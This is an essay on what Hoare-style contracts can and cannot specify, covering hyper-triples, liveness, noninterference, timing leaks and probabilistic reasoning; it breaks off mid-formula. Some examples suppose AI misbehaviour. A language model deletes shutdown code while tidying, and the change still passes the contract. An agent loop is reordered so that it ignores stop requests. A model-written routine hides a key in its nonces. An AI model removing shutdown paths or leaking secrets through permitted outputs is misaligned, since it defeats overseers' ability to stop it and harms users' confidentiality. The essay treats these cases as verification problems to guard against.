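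Every set R of pairs comes from some triple. To find one, let n stand for a complete state:

{the state is n} C {(n, the state) belongs to R}

*Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) uses the same device, with one logical variable for the initial value of each program variable. A contract of several triples allows only the pairs that every triple allows. This is again a set of pairs, so adding triples to a contract can't state a new kind of property.

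A triple can therefore state a property of programs exactly when the property passes the following test. If each pair of a program C is also a pair of some program with the property, then C has the property too. Any property of the form "all pairs belong to R" passes, because each pair of C then comes from a program whose pairs all belong to R. Conversely, suppose a property passes, and let R contain all pairs of all programs that have it. Every program with the property has all its pairs in R, and every program whose pairs are all in R has the property by the test, so the triple for R states the property.

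If a program is treated as the set of its possible behaviours, the properties that triples state are closed under subsets and unions. Removing some of a program's possible behaviours can't make it lose such a property. If two programs have the property, so does any program that behaves in each run like one of the two.

Dardinier and Müller give the example of a program that sets x to a random integer from 0 to 9. A triple can state that x ends up in this range, but no triple can state that all ten values are possible. From any initial state, the program x := 4 ends in a state that the random program can also reach, so it satisfies every triple that the random program satisfies.

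Total correctness has the same limit. We can treat "never finishes" as an outcome, so that a program has the pair (s, never finishes) if it can run forever from s. For every starting state that satisfies P, the triple [P] C [Q] rules out this outcome and all final states outside Q. The allowed pairs still form a fixed set, so the same argument about subsets and unions applies.

### Some input still reaches the stop branch

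Here are three programs that read a number x and decide whether to stop:

```
A:  if x = 1 then stopped := true else stopped := false
B:  if x = 2 then stopped := true else stopped := false
N:  stopped := false
```

The final value of `stopped` is as follows:

| Input | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | true | false | false |
| x = 2 | false | true | false |
| any other x | false | false | false |

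A and B each have an input that can stop them, but N has none. N behaves like B when x is 1 and like A for every other input, so each of its pairs is also a pair of A or B. Any triple true of both A and B is therefore true of N. All three programs always finish, so this also holds for total correctness.

Suppose the contract for a shutdown routine requires that whenever `stopped` is true, the program has saved its data and closed its connections. If a language model deletes the shutdown code while tidying up, the new program still satisfies the contract, because `stopped` is never true.

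Naming the input solves this problem. The triple [x = 1] C [stopped = true] is true of A and false of B and N. In most systems this is also the better specification, since whoever wants to stop the program has to know which input to send. A logical variable can't replace the number, because [x = n] C [stopped = true] would mean that every input stops the program.

Naming the input works less well if the program makes random choices. The triple then requires every run with x = 1 to stop, which is stronger than saying that the program can stop.

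### Proving that something can happen

"Some run ends with stopped = true" is the negation of the triple {true} C {stopped = false}. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives the general rule that a triple {P} C {Q} is false exactly when some state that satisfies P can lead to a final state that does not satisfy Q.

Hoare logic has no general way to prove such a negation. Dardinier and Müller illustrate this with a program that sets x to an arbitrary integer. The triple with precondition "true" and postcondition x ≥ 5 is false, because the program may set x to 3. But no satisfiable precondition guarantees x < 5 either, because it may also set x to 7. By contrast, a single test run of A with x = 1 shows that the stop branch is reachable.

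*Incorrectness logic*, which Peter O'Hearn published in 2019, provides proofs of this kind for whole sets of final states. In his definition, as reproduced by Bruni and Gori (2024) in *Program analysis*, a statement has a "presumption" P and a "result" Q, and it is true if every state in Q is the final state of some run that starts in P. O'Hearn writes this as [P] C [Q], which is also the notation for total correctness, so the examples below use ⟨P⟩ C ⟨Q⟩. Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare (2021) explain in *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* that the postcondition of a Hoare triple includes all reachable final states and may include others, while O'Hearn's result includes only reachable ones and may omit some.

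For program A, the triple ⟨true⟩ A ⟨x = 1 and stopped = true⟩ is true. The triple ⟨true⟩ A ⟨stopped = true⟩ is false because its result includes the state x = 3, stopped = true, which A can't reach.

The two kinds of triple are independent, as one of Bruni and Gori's examples shows. Their program sets y to 42 if x is even and otherwise does nothing.

| Condition before | Condition after | Hoare triple | Incorrectness triple |
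|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | false: x = 1 ends with y = 0 | true |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | true | false: no run ends with x = 1 and y = 42 |

A true incorrectness triple can refute a Hoare triple. The one for A shows that {true} A {stopped = false} is false, since it gives a reachable state that violates the postcondition. For this to work, the incorrectness triple's result must include at least one state. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) includes O'Hearn's rule that ⟨P⟩ C ⟨false⟩ is true for every program, much as {false} C {Q} is in Hoare logic.

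A proof in incorrectness logic can show that a bug is reachable by following one branch of each conditional and a few passes of each loop, whereas a Hoare proof has to cover every path. This makes incorrectness logic useful for finding bugs in large codebases. Bruni and Gori report that developers at Facebook, where O'Hearn worked, made more than 100,000 changes a week and lost trust in tools that raised false alarms. A proved incorrectness triple with a non-empty result can't be a false alarm, as long as the model of the program is right and the triple's presumption describes states that can really occur.

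Even so, no single incorrectness triple separates both A and B from N. The final states that A and B share all have stopped = false, and N reaches them from the same inputs. A and B therefore need separate triples with different results, for example x = 1 and stopped = true for A.

Dardinier and Müller's logic can state the property directly, because its conditions describe sets of states instead of single states. The precondition is "the set of starting states contains every state", and the postcondition is "the set of final states contains one with stopped = true". A and B satisfy this *hyper-triple* and N doesn't. For programs with random choices, triples in *Outcome Logic* (2023) can also state that at least one run from x = 1 stops, without requiring that all of them do.

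### Events between start and finish

A pair contains only the two ends of a run. Consider code that copies a secret into a public file and then deletes the copy:

{public = empty and secret = k}
public := secret; public := empty
{public = empty and secret = k}

Code that does nothing satisfies the same triple. If the public file is empty at the start, both programs finish in the state in which they started, so no triple with this precondition is true of one and false of the other, however detailed its postcondition. But another program could read the file before the deletion.

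A ghost variable can record what happens between the initial and final states. Suppose the list `log` starts empty and every write to the public file also appends the written value to `log`. The copying code then ends with `log = [k, empty]`, and the code that does nothing ends with an empty list. The postcondition "k does not occur in `log`" is true only for the code that does nothing.

If the author of the code also writes the updates to `log`, a careless or hostile author can leave one out. It is safer to put the update into the contract of the routine that writes to the file:

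```
method WritePublic(v: int)
  modifies this
  ensures log == old(log) + [v]
```

Here `log` is a ghost field of the object that manages the file, and `old(log)` is its value before the call. Every call to WritePublic now adds an entry to `log`, and the calling code can't prevent this. The method's body must still be verified or trusted, and the calling code must have no other way to write to the file.

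A history doesn't have to be complete. Lamport's two message counters record only how many messages the processes have sent and received. Dardinier and Müller suggest an even smaller history for run-time errors, a Boolean variable `err` that becomes true when an error occurs and makes the program skip everything after the error.

If the state includes a full history of the run, a triple can state any condition that each finished run must meet on its own, including conditions on order such as "approval comes before payment". It still can't state that some input reaches the stop branch, because each run of N, even with its history, is also a run of A or B. The condition on `log` also doesn't rule out code that writes k + 1 instead of k. Showing that public outputs reveal nothing about the secret requires comparing runs with different secrets, as noninterference does.

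The postcondition also applies only at the end of a run. If the code copies the secret and then enters an endless loop, the triple with the postcondition "k does not occur in log" is still true.

### Programs that never finish

An endless loop satisfies every partial-correctness triple, even one whose postcondition is "false". In *Partial correctness explained to children!*, Moy (2008) explained this to a user of the C verifier Frama-C whose postcondition came after an infinite loop. By default, the plug-in they were using didn't require loops to terminate.

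Requiring termination is the right answer for a sorting routine but not for a service that is meant to run indefinitely. Here is a simplified main loop for an AI agent:

```
while true do
    if poll() = stop then pending := true;
    if steps > 0 then
        do_step();  steps := steps − 1
    else if pending then
        task := none;  pending := false
    else
        steps := plan(task)
```

In each pass, `poll` checks for a message from the user. If the agent has steps left in its current action, it carries out one of them. If it has none left, it drops its task when a stop request is pending and otherwise asks a language model to plan the next action. Suppose `plan` returns the number of steps in that action, at most 20, and the three routines do not change `steps` or `pending` themselves.

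Because the loop never ends, every partial-correctness triple about the whole loop is true, which makes these triples useless. A total-correctness triple about it is false unless no state satisfies its precondition. But triples about parts of the loop are informative. Hoare's loop rule derives {I} loop {false} from a proof of {I} body {I}, where I is the loop invariant. If I is "0 ≤ steps ≤ 20" and holds when the loop starts, the triple for the body shows that I holds at the beginning of every later pass.

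This does not cover the states in the middle of a pass. A *step invariant* must hold initially and after every step of the program. If I holds initially and {I} S {I} holds for each step S, then by induction I holds in every state of every run. The invariant may also depend on which statement comes next. In the agent's loop, for example, it must include the condition that `steps` is positive whenever the next statement is `steps := steps − 1`, because otherwise `steps` could become negative.

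If code copies the secret and then loops forever, the step invariant "k does not occur in log" fails right after the first write. A step invariant about a history variable thus catches a violation that the program's final triple misses. Hyper-triples don't help with programs that never finish, because they too cover only runs that finish. Dardinier and Müller leave endless runs to future work.

### Safety and liveness

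Step invariants cannot express some properties of endless runs, and the definitions of safety and liveness show which ones. Lamport formalised safety in 1984. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider proposed a slightly different definition of safety and the first general definition of liveness.

A run can be modeled as an infinite sequence of states, in which a finished run repeats its last state forever. A property is then a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

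- A property is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
- It is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The agent never has more than 20 steps left" is a safety property because if `steps` ever reaches 21, nothing later can undo the violation.

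"The agent eventually obeys every stop request" is a liveness property, because even if a request has been pending for a million passes, the agent might obey it in the next one. Alpern and Schneider call this type of property guaranteed service. Under these definitions, partial correctness is still a safety property and termination is a liveness property.

No step invariant can state the property about stop requests, even if it can refer to the complete history. If an agent ignores a request forever, the run up to any point is also the beginning of another run in which the agent later obeys. An invariant that holds throughout all the good runs therefore also holds for every state and history in the bad one.

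Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. A run violates the safety part as soon as it has a beginning that can no longer lead to a run with the original property. A run violates the liveness part only if it satisfies the safety part but lacks the original property. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies it. If the beginning can still lead to a run with the original property, that run satisfies the liveness part. Otherwise, the beginning already violates the safety part, so every continuation satisfies the liveness part. For total correctness, the two parts are partial correctness and termination.

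The division matters in practice because a safety proof uses an invariant, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that can't decrease forever.

### Obeying every stop request

For the agent's loop, this quantity is `steps`. The proof needs a total-correctness triple about one pass, with z as a logical variable:

[pending and steps = z] body [not pending or steps < z]

If z is greater than 0, the agent carries out a step and `steps` falls by one. If z is 0, the agent obeys the request and `pending` becomes false. Since `steps` can't fall below zero, the agent must eventually obey. The triple alone doesn't state this. The conclusion also requires the argument used to prove termination, which combines infinitely many passes and in effect shows that the loop `while pending do body` always finishes.

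Now suppose someone reorders the tests so that the agent plans a new action whenever it has a task and checks `pending` only when it has none. If `steps` is 0 and a request is pending, `steps` may jump to 20. The triple is then false, and a user with a long task might wait forever. The invariant 0 ≤ steps ≤ 20 still holds, so a proof of that invariant wouldn't reveal the problem.

The square brackets in the triple also mean that each pass must finish. If `plan` waits for a reply from a language model and the connection hangs, the agent never reaches the next pass. To prove the triple, the developers need a contract for `plan` that guarantees it returns, which in practice means a time limit on the call.

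"Eventually" is a weak promise, since it allows a delay of a hundred years. For the agent one can promise more. Let the ghost variable `waited` count the passes since the request arrived, including the pass in which `poll` read it. After every pass, the following condition holds:

pending implies waited + steps ≤ 20

Each further pass either adds one to `waited` and subtracts one from `steps`, or obeys the request. The agent therefore obeys no later than the 21st pass. A deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because a missed deadline shows after finitely many steps. A specification should usually include a deadline, because it is more useful to the person waiting and an invariant is enough to prove it.

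If no fixed limit exists, *temporal logic* can state the property in one formula. Amir Pnueli introduced it for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas describe whole runs, including endless ones, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually":

□ (pending implies ◇ not pending)

The formula means that whenever a request is pending, it later stops being pending. In this loop, only obeying the request can do that. Temporal logic can also express assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that the operating system keeps giving the agent processor time. Proving the formula still requires a decreasing quantity or, if the program has only finitely many states, a model checker that examines all of them.

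Each formula in this form of temporal logic describes a single run, so the logic shares one limit with triples. Every run of program N is also a run of A or B, so N satisfies every formula that A and B both satisfy. Stating that some input reaches the stop branch requires a logic that can express "there is a run in which", such as a branching-time temporal logic.

| Property | Can a triple about the whole program state it? | What one must add |
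|---|---|---|
| If the program finishes, its result is right for its input. | yes | logical variables for the initial values |
| The program finishes. | yes, with total correctness | nothing to state it; a decreasing quantity to prove it for loops |
| Input 1 always stops the program. | yes, with total correctness | nothing |
| Some input stops the program. | no | a named input, an incorrectness triple with a non-empty result, or a hyper-triple |
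| No finished run ever wrote the secret to the public file. | only with a history | a ghost variable that records every write |
| An endless agent never has more than 20 steps left. | no | a step invariant, proved by triples about single steps |
| An endless agent obeys each stop request within 21 passes. | no | an invariant with a ghost counter |
| An endless agent eventually obeys each stop request. | no | temporal logic to state it, and a decreasing quantity to prove it |
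| Public outputs reveal nothing about the secret. | no | a comparison of several runs |
| The program fails in at most one run in a million. | no | probabilities |

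## Secrecy and other properties that compare runs

Suppose a program reads a secret h and leaves its result in a public variable l. If changing h never changes l, someone who sees only public data learns nothing about h from the result. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this idea as *noninterference* in 1982, for systems with several users. Under their definition, as Clarkson and Schneider restate it in *Hyperproperties* (2009), deleting every command from users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference became a basis for security policies in military systems that hold data of several secrecy levels.

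For a program that runs once and finishes, noninterference means that any two runs that start with the same public values also end with the same public values, even if their secret values differ.

### Why no triple can state noninterference

Let h be true or false, and take these three programs:

```
Zero:  l := 0
One:   l := 1
Leak:  if h then l := 1 else l := 0
```

| Secret | l after Zero | l after One | l after Leak |
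|---|---|---|---|
| h = false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h = true | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zero and One ignore the secret h, while Leak copies it into l. When h is false, Leak starts and ends in the same states as Zero, and when h is true, in the same states as One. A triple can only forbid pairs of initial and final states, so any triple true of both Zero and One is also true of Leak. A triple that stated noninterference would have to be true of Zero and One and false of Leak, so no such triple exists. Total correctness doesn't help, because all three programs finish. A ghost variable that logs every write to l doesn't help either, because Leak writes the same values as the other two.

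One can still use a triple to show that a particular program keeps its secret. If Zero satisfies {true} Zero {l = 0}, its result can't depend on h. More generally, suppose someone can write the public result as a function f of the public input p. With v as a logical variable, the triple

{p = v} C {l = f(v)}

then implies noninterference for the runs that finish. It also says more than necessary. For example, {true} C {l = 0} rejects One, which leaks nothing. But this means that some ordinary contracts already protect secrets. The full contract for the largest element of a public list determines the result from the list alone, so no program that meets it can hide anything else in the result.

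Clarkson and Schneider called properties like noninterference *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. It amounts to a list of acceptable programs, each represented by the set of all its runs. Noninterference contains the set of Zero's runs and the set of One's runs, but not the set of Leak's runs. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

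### Two copies of the program

A triple covers one run at a time, but one can write a program that contains two. Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk published this method in 2004 under the name *self-composition*. One copies the program, renames the variables so that the copies share none, and runs one copy after the other. Noninterference is then an ordinary triple about the combined program:

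{l1 = l2} C1; C2 {l1 = l2}

The precondition doesn't mention h1 and h2, so the triple covers every combination of secrets. For Leak, the combined program is

```
if h1 then l1 := 1 else l1 := 0;
if h2 then l2 := 1 else l2 := 0
```

Working backwards from l1 = l2 through the second line gives "(h2 implies l1 = 1) and (not h2 implies l1 = 0)". Going back through the first line replaces l1 by 1 if h1 is true and by 0 if it is false. In the first case the condition simplifies to "h2", and in the second to "not h2". Together they give the weakest precondition

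h1 = h2

The precondition l1 = l2 doesn't imply this, so the triple is false. In the counterexample, h1 = true and h2 = false, and the final values are l1 = 1 and l2 = 0, which is the leak. For Zero, the same calculation gives 0 = 0, and the proof succeeds.

This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns triples about the program itself. The combined program for Leak can end with l1 = 1 and l2 = 0, but two copies of Zero or two copies of One cannot.

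Noninterference is too strict for programs whose purpose is to reveal something about a secret. A login routine has to reveal whether the guess g equals the password h. With two copies, one can write this exception into the precondition:

{g1 = g2 and (g1 = h1) = (g2 = h2)} C1; C2 {l1 = l2}

The triple compares only runs in which the same guess is right both times or wrong both times. A routine that only answers yes or no satisfies it. A routine that also reports the number of correct letters doesn't, because "cat" is wrong whether the secret is "car" or "dog" but has two correct letters in the first case and none in the second.

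Pointers make self-composition harder because pointers with different names can refer to the same memory cell. Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues (2022) show this in *Certified Verification of Relational Properties* with two C programs that swap the contents of two cells, one using a helper variable and the other using arithmetic. To prove by self-composition that both give the same result, one has to run them in sequence and assume that neither pointer of one program refers to the same cell as either pointer of the other. Otherwise the first program's writes might change the second program's input. With pointers to pointers, such assumptions can become very hard to write down. Blatter and colleagues avoid them by giving each program its own memory in the logic and generating the verification conditions directly from the separate programs. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant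 Coq.

### Running the copies in step

Loops cause a different problem. In this program, n and s are public, and h and t are secret:

```
s := 0;  t := 0;  i := 0;
while i < n do
    s := (31 × s + i) mod 97;
    t := t + h;
    i := i + 1
```

The value of s never depends on the secret h. But if the two copies run in sequence, the verifier can conclude that s1 = s2 only if the invariants determine s exactly, for instance as F(i), where F(0) = 0 and F(i + 1) = (31 × F(i) + i) mod 97. Somebody must therefore describe the whole calculation just to show that it doesn't depend on h.

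The proof becomes easy if the copies take turns, one pass each. The invariant is then

n1 = n2 and i1 = i2 and s1 = s2

Every pair of passes preserves it, because both copies apply the same formula to the same values. The proof needs neither F nor any fact about h.

Nick Benton's *relational Hoare logic*, also from 2004, has rules for such proofs. Its triples contain two programs. In one common notation, {P} C ~ D {Q} means that if P holds of the two initial states and both programs finish, Q holds of the two final states. Noninterference is written {l1 = l2} C ~ C {l1 = l2}. For two loops, an invariant relating both states is enough if it guarantees that the loops stop after the same number of passes. If n were secret in the example, one copy might keep looping after the other had stopped, and the proof would need further rules for that case.

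C and D can also be different programs. One can then prove that an optimised routine gives the same results as a simple one without specifying what those results are.

Checking some properties requires comparing more than two runs. Many sorting routines let the user supply a comparison function cmp(x, y), which returns a negative number, zero or a positive number. It should be transitive: if cmp(x, y) ≥ 0 and cmp(y, z) ≥ 0, then cmp(x, z) ≥ 0. Suppose cmp takes prices in cents and treats those that differ by at most one cent as equal. Then cmp(10, 11) and cmp(11, 12) are both 0, but cmp(10, 12) is negative. Any two of these results could come from a transitive function, so all three are needed to show the mistake.

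In 2016, Marcelo Sousa and Isil Dillig published *Cartesian Hoare logic*, a logic for reasoning about any fixed number k of runs of the same program. A *k-safety* property is one that can be checked by examining all combinations of k runs. Noninterference is a 2-safety property and transitivity is a 3-safety property. Associativity is a 4-safety property because the equation (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) contains four additions, each a separate run.

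### When one run requires another

If a program makes arbitrary choices, two runs with identical inputs can have different results, and noninterference fails even if no secret gets out. Dardinier and Müller illustrate this with the first two of these programs:

```
Mask:    y := any integer;          l := h + y
Capped:  y := any integer up to 9;  l := h + y
Bare:    y := 0;                    l := h + y
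```

Here h is an integer. In Mask, l can be any integer regardless of h, so seeing l rules out no value of h. In Capped, l = 20 shows that h is at least 11. Bare reveals h directly.

*Generalized noninterference* separates Mask from the other two. It requires that for any two runs r and r′ with the same public inputs, there is another run with those inputs that has the secret of r and the public result of r′. Mask satisfies this, since y in the third run can be the result of r′ minus the secret of r. Capped doesn't satisfy it. Suppose r has the secret 0, and r′ has the secret 11, y = 9 and the result l = 20. A run with the secret 0 would need y = 20 to get the same result, which Capped doesn't allow.

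The definition depends only on which results are possible. A version of Mask that chooses y = 0 in 99 out of 100 runs would still satisfy it, although l would then usually equal h.

A triple about k copies of a program cannot express generalized noninterference, for any fixed k. Such a triple forbids certain combinations of k runs. Every run of Bare is also a run of Mask, so Bare satisfies every such triple that Mask satisfies. But Bare reveals h, which Mask hides, because Bare lacks some of Mask's runs. A program can also violate the limit on mean response time by lacking runs, since removing its fast runs can push the mean above one second.

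### Hyper-triples

Dardinier and Müller's Hyper Hoare Logic handles both forms of noninterference. Its conditions describe sets of states, and a hyper-triple {P} C {Q} is true if, for every set S of initial states that satisfies P, the set of all final states that C can reach from S satisfies Q.

Let same(l) mean that all states in a set have the same value of l. Noninterference is then

{same(l)} C {same(l)}

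To see that Leak violates it, let S contain two states with l = 0, one with h true and one with h false. S satisfies same(l), but the final states have l = 1 and l = 0.

Generalized noninterference has the same precondition. If C doesn't change h, the postcondition is that for any two states s and s′ in the final set, the set also contains a state with the h of s and the l of s′. No triple about a fixed number of copies of C can express the requirement that such a state exist.

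Conditions on sets require different proof rules, because a postcondition can hold for each branch of a conditional and still fail for the whole. In Leak, the first branch's final states all have l = 1, and the second's all have l = 0. Each of these sets satisfies same(l), but their union doesn't. In Dardinier and Müller's rule for choosing between branches, the postcondition is therefore only that the final set is a union of two sets, one satisfying the first branch's postcondition and the other satisfying the second's.

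They also determined exactly what hyper-triples can state. An ordinary triple allows a fixed set of pairs, while a hyper-triple allows a fixed collection of *sets* of pairs. Every such collection has a hyper-triple that expresses it, as long as there are enough logical variables to record a complete initial state. The proof uses a precondition that puts every program state into S, with logical variables recording its values. The final states still carry these records, so the postcondition can check whether all of the program's pairs together form an allowed set.

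The rules for hyper-triples prove every true hyper-triple, and for every false one there is a true hyper-triple that refutes it. To refute noninterference for Leak, one adds to the precondition that S contains a state with h true and a state with h false. The new postcondition is that two final states differ in l.

These theorems cover only runs that finish, because only those produce pairs. Consider this program, where h is again true or false:

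```
while h do skip;
l := 0
```

If h is true, the program runs forever and adds nothing to the set of final states. Every final state has l = 0, so the hyper-triple for noninterference and the partial-correctness triple about two copies are both true. But a user who keeps waiting for an answer can guess that h is true. Some definitions deliberately permit leaks through whether a program terminates, including *observational determinism*, which Clarkson and Schneider describe. In an appendix, Dardinier and Müller define a stronger hyper-triple that also requires a finishing run from every initial state, which this program does not satisfy.

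For systems that run forever, the slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* argue that existing logics are enough when combined with self-composition. The slides use TLA, and one of their examples is a form of noninterference that requires another run to exist. TLA+, the specification language based on TLA, already has industrial users and a model checker.

### Permitted results that carry a secret

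A program *refines* a specification if the specification allows every run of the program. If all allowed runs have some ordinary property, so do all runs of the program, and much of software development relies on this. A hyperproperty, however, can hold for a specification and fail for a program that refines it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h, choosing arbitrarily. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system keeps h secret. A program that always outputs h refines this system but reveals h. Researchers call this the *refinement paradox*. Bare and Mask are another example, since Bare refines Mask.

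The paradox affects ordinary contracts. A *nonce* is a number that a protocol uses only once, for example so that an attacker can't pass off an old message as a new one. Protocols often send it unencrypted. Suppose the contract for a routine that creates nonces says only that the result n must not be in the set of numbers already used. If `count` goes up by one at every call and stays below 2^64, both of these bodies meet the contract:

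```
n := count
n := key × 2^64 + count
```

Neither body ever repeats a nonce, but anyone who sees a nonce from the second can recover the key by dividing the nonce by 2^64 and ignoring the remainder.

The contract permits the same nonces whatever the key is, so the leak comes from how the routine chooses among them. If a language model writes the routine, the model determines how that choice is made. A verifier that checks only the contract accepts both bodies. A contract that leaves much less freedom can still allow a leak. For example, a routine that returns the position of a largest element may return either end of [7, 3, 7], and can reveal one secret bit by which end it picks. A leak can also be accidental. If a contract allows any bytes as padding at the end of a record, a careless program might fill the space with whatever a reused buffer still contains, which could include a password.

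The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the result exactly, such as n = count. Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves safety hyperproperties, which include the two-run form of noninterference, because removing runs can't create a bad pair. If the specification satisfies two-run noninterference, so does every program that meets it, whoever writes it.

Another protection is to keep the key away from the routine, which doesn't need it. In separation logic, leaving the key's memory cell out of the precondition does this, because the code is then not allowed to read that cell. If neither protection is practical, somebody has to prove that the finished code satisfies noninterference as well as its contract. When nonces must be random, the proof can treat the random numbers as an extra input with the same value in both copies.

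These properties do not cover secrets that the model had access to when it wrote the code. Suppose the key 7391 was in the model's prompt and the model writes `n := 7391 + count`. This program satisfies noninterference because it reads no secret at run time, but its first nonce, when `count` is 0, is the key. Keeping the key out of the prompt is easier than detecting the leak by comparing runs, which would require comparing the programs that the model writes for different keys.

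### Tools and proof effort

For functions without side effects, ordinary tools are enough. In Lean, noninterference for a function f with a public input p and a secret input is a one-line statement:

```
∀ p h1 h2, f p h1 = f p h2
```

Dafny can state the same property as a lemma about a function. Only code with loops and changing memory needs the special methods, because a verifier checks such code against contracts about single runs.

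The largest recent application discussed here is to machine code. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) developed a relational logic in the proof assistant HOL Light and applied it to s2n-bignum, a library of large-integer arithmetic that Amazon uses for encryption. Fast versions of its routines are hard to verify directly. For 15 pairs of routines, the team instead proved that the fast version gives the same results as one that is easier to verify, so the correctness proof for the easier version also applies to the fast one. These proofs take 19,000 lines in total. Some of the optimised routines handle up to 38% more operations in the same time.

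Mazzucato and colleagues also proved for two routines that the sequence of memory accesses and branches doesn't depend on secret data, since an attacker can partly infer this sequence from timing. The following table shows the length of the proofs:

| Routine | Instructions | Correct results only | Correct results and secrecy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a large integer | 16 | 180 lines | 277 lines |
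| Invert a number modulo 2^255 − 19 | 1,033 | 2,303 lines | 2,633 lines |

The combined proofs use an ordinary triple instead of comparing two runs, and give the sequence as an explicit function of the public data, like f in the triple for l above. For the copying routine, a separate relational proof of secrecy took 276 lines, almost as many as the combined proof of both properties. Once a correctness proof exists, the ordinary triple can therefore take less work, at least for these two routines. The extra work is writing the function, which for the inversion routine includes 90 memory accesses. The team wants to automate this step.

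Tools for properties that require the existence of another run have to trade generality against automation. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) compares two of them. Hypra, a verifier based on Hyper Hoare Logic, accepts very general hyperproperties but often needs detailed invariants or other guidance from the user. ForEx is more automatic because it accepts only properties of the form "for all runs there exist other runs". The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) finds relatively few machine-checked formalisations of hyperproperties, despite their importance for security.

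Hyper Hoare Logic originally did not cover memory cells or pointers. In *Hyper Separation Logic*, Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026) add them and prove the extended logic sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. They describe it as the first program logic for pointer programs that can mix "for all runs" and "there is a run" in any order. In one of their examples, a program calls two procedures in turn. By contract, the first procedure's results depend only on its input, and the other procedure satisfies generalized noninterference. Their version of the frame rule lets them combine these contracts to prove generalized noninterference for the whole program without examining either procedure's code.

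Their frame rule has a restriction that the ordinary one doesn't need. The condition added to the precondition and postcondition can't require that some state exists, because in the postcondition this would mean that at least one run finishes, and the code might run forever.

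## Running time, probability and calls to a learned model

Hyper-triples, which can compare runs, specify more than ordinary triples can, but only about what the program state records. Two programs with the same pairs of initial and final states satisfy the same triples and hyper-triples, even if one takes a second and the other an hour, or one fails in half of its runs and the other in one in a million. No contract can distinguish them unless the model includes time or probability.

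### Running time

These two programs compare a four-byte guess g with a secret h:

```
Early:  i := 0;
        while i < 4 and g[i] = h[i] do i := i + 1;
        l := (i = 4)

Full:   i := 0;  d := 0;
        while i < 4 do
            d := d or (g[i] xor h[i]);  i := i + 1;
        l := (d = 0)
```

The `xor` of two bytes is 0 exactly when they are equal, and `or` keeps every bit that has ever been 1, so d is 0 at the end only if all four bytes match. If i and d are temporary variables that disappear at the end, both programs have the same pairs, so the same triples are true of both.

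Early stops at the first wrong byte, so an attacker who can measure its running time can find the secret one byte at a time. The attacker tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and then does the same for each later byte. A four-byte secret takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses this way, compared with up to 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, using only the yes-or-no answers. If the measurements are noisy, the attacker has to repeat each guess, but the total still grows only in proportion to the length of the secret, as Mazzucato and colleagues point out for a machine-code version of Early.

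A ghost variable can add running time to the program state. Suppose `cost` increases by one on each pass through either loop. Then {cost = 0} Full {cost = 4} is true, but for Early one can prove only that `cost` is at most 4, because its final value is the number of bytes that match before the first mismatch. A triple with such a counter can specify a time limit, and both programs meet a limit of 4 passes.

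"The cost does not depend on the secret" compares two runs. With self-composition it becomes

{g1 = g2 and cost1 = cost2} C1; C2 {cost1 = cost2}

Early violates this triple because, for a guess starting with 7, it makes at least one pass when the secret starts with 7 and none when the secret starts with 9. Full satisfies the triple, and here the single-run triple with `cost = 4` is enough to show that.

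Programmers call code like Full *constant-time*, although its running time may depend on public data such as the length of the input. Compilation can easily remove this property, because a compiler that guarantees only to preserve a program's results may turn Full into Early, which gives the same results.

### What a counter leaves out

Counting steps doesn't catch every timing leak on real hardware. The statement `l := table[h]` makes one memory access whatever the value of h. But the processor keeps recently used memory in a fast cache, so another program on the same machine can sometimes work out from its own access times which part of the table the first program read.

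For its secrecy proofs, Mazzucato's team therefore adds a list of events, rather than a number, to the state. Each memory access adds its address and size to the list, and each branch adds its starting point and destination. For `table[h]`, two runs with different secrets produce different lists because the address differs. Instructions whose duration varies with their operands, such as division, would also belong on the list, but the team's model leaves them undefined.

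*Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) reduces a similar check to ordinary assertions about two copies of the program. It starts from a list of variables that might carry a secret into a branch or an address. An ordinary verifier then tries to prove that each variable has the same value in both copies. If it succeeds for all of them, the program is constant-time.

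Even the event list covers only instructions that the program actually executes. To save time, a processor may predict how a branch will go and start on the instructions after it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the cache may still reveal what those instructions read. Mazzucato's team leaves this *speculative execution* to future work. The team's proofs also don't cover power consumption, though the team expects it to be easy to add.

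### Probability

Suppose two programs each set `failed` to true or false, the first choosing true with probability 1/2 and the second with probability one in a million. Both can end with either value from any starting state, so they have the same possible pairs of initial and final states. "Fails with probability below 1%" is true only of the second program, so it can't be expressed as a relation between initial and final states, because such a relation doesn't include how likely each pair is.

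*Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) traces the standard method for reasoning about such programs to Dexter Kozen's work of 1983 and 1985, which Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed further in 2005. This method replaces conditions with *expectations*, which assign each state a non-negative number instead of true or false (*Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, 2023). An ordinary condition Q becomes the expectation [Q], which is 1 where Q is true and 0 elsewhere. The *weakest preexpectation* wp(C, f) gives, for each initial state, the average value of f after C runs. If f is [Q], this average is the probability that C finishes in a state satisfying Q.

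The rules work backwards, like Dijkstra's:

```
wp(x := e, f)                    =  f[x := e]
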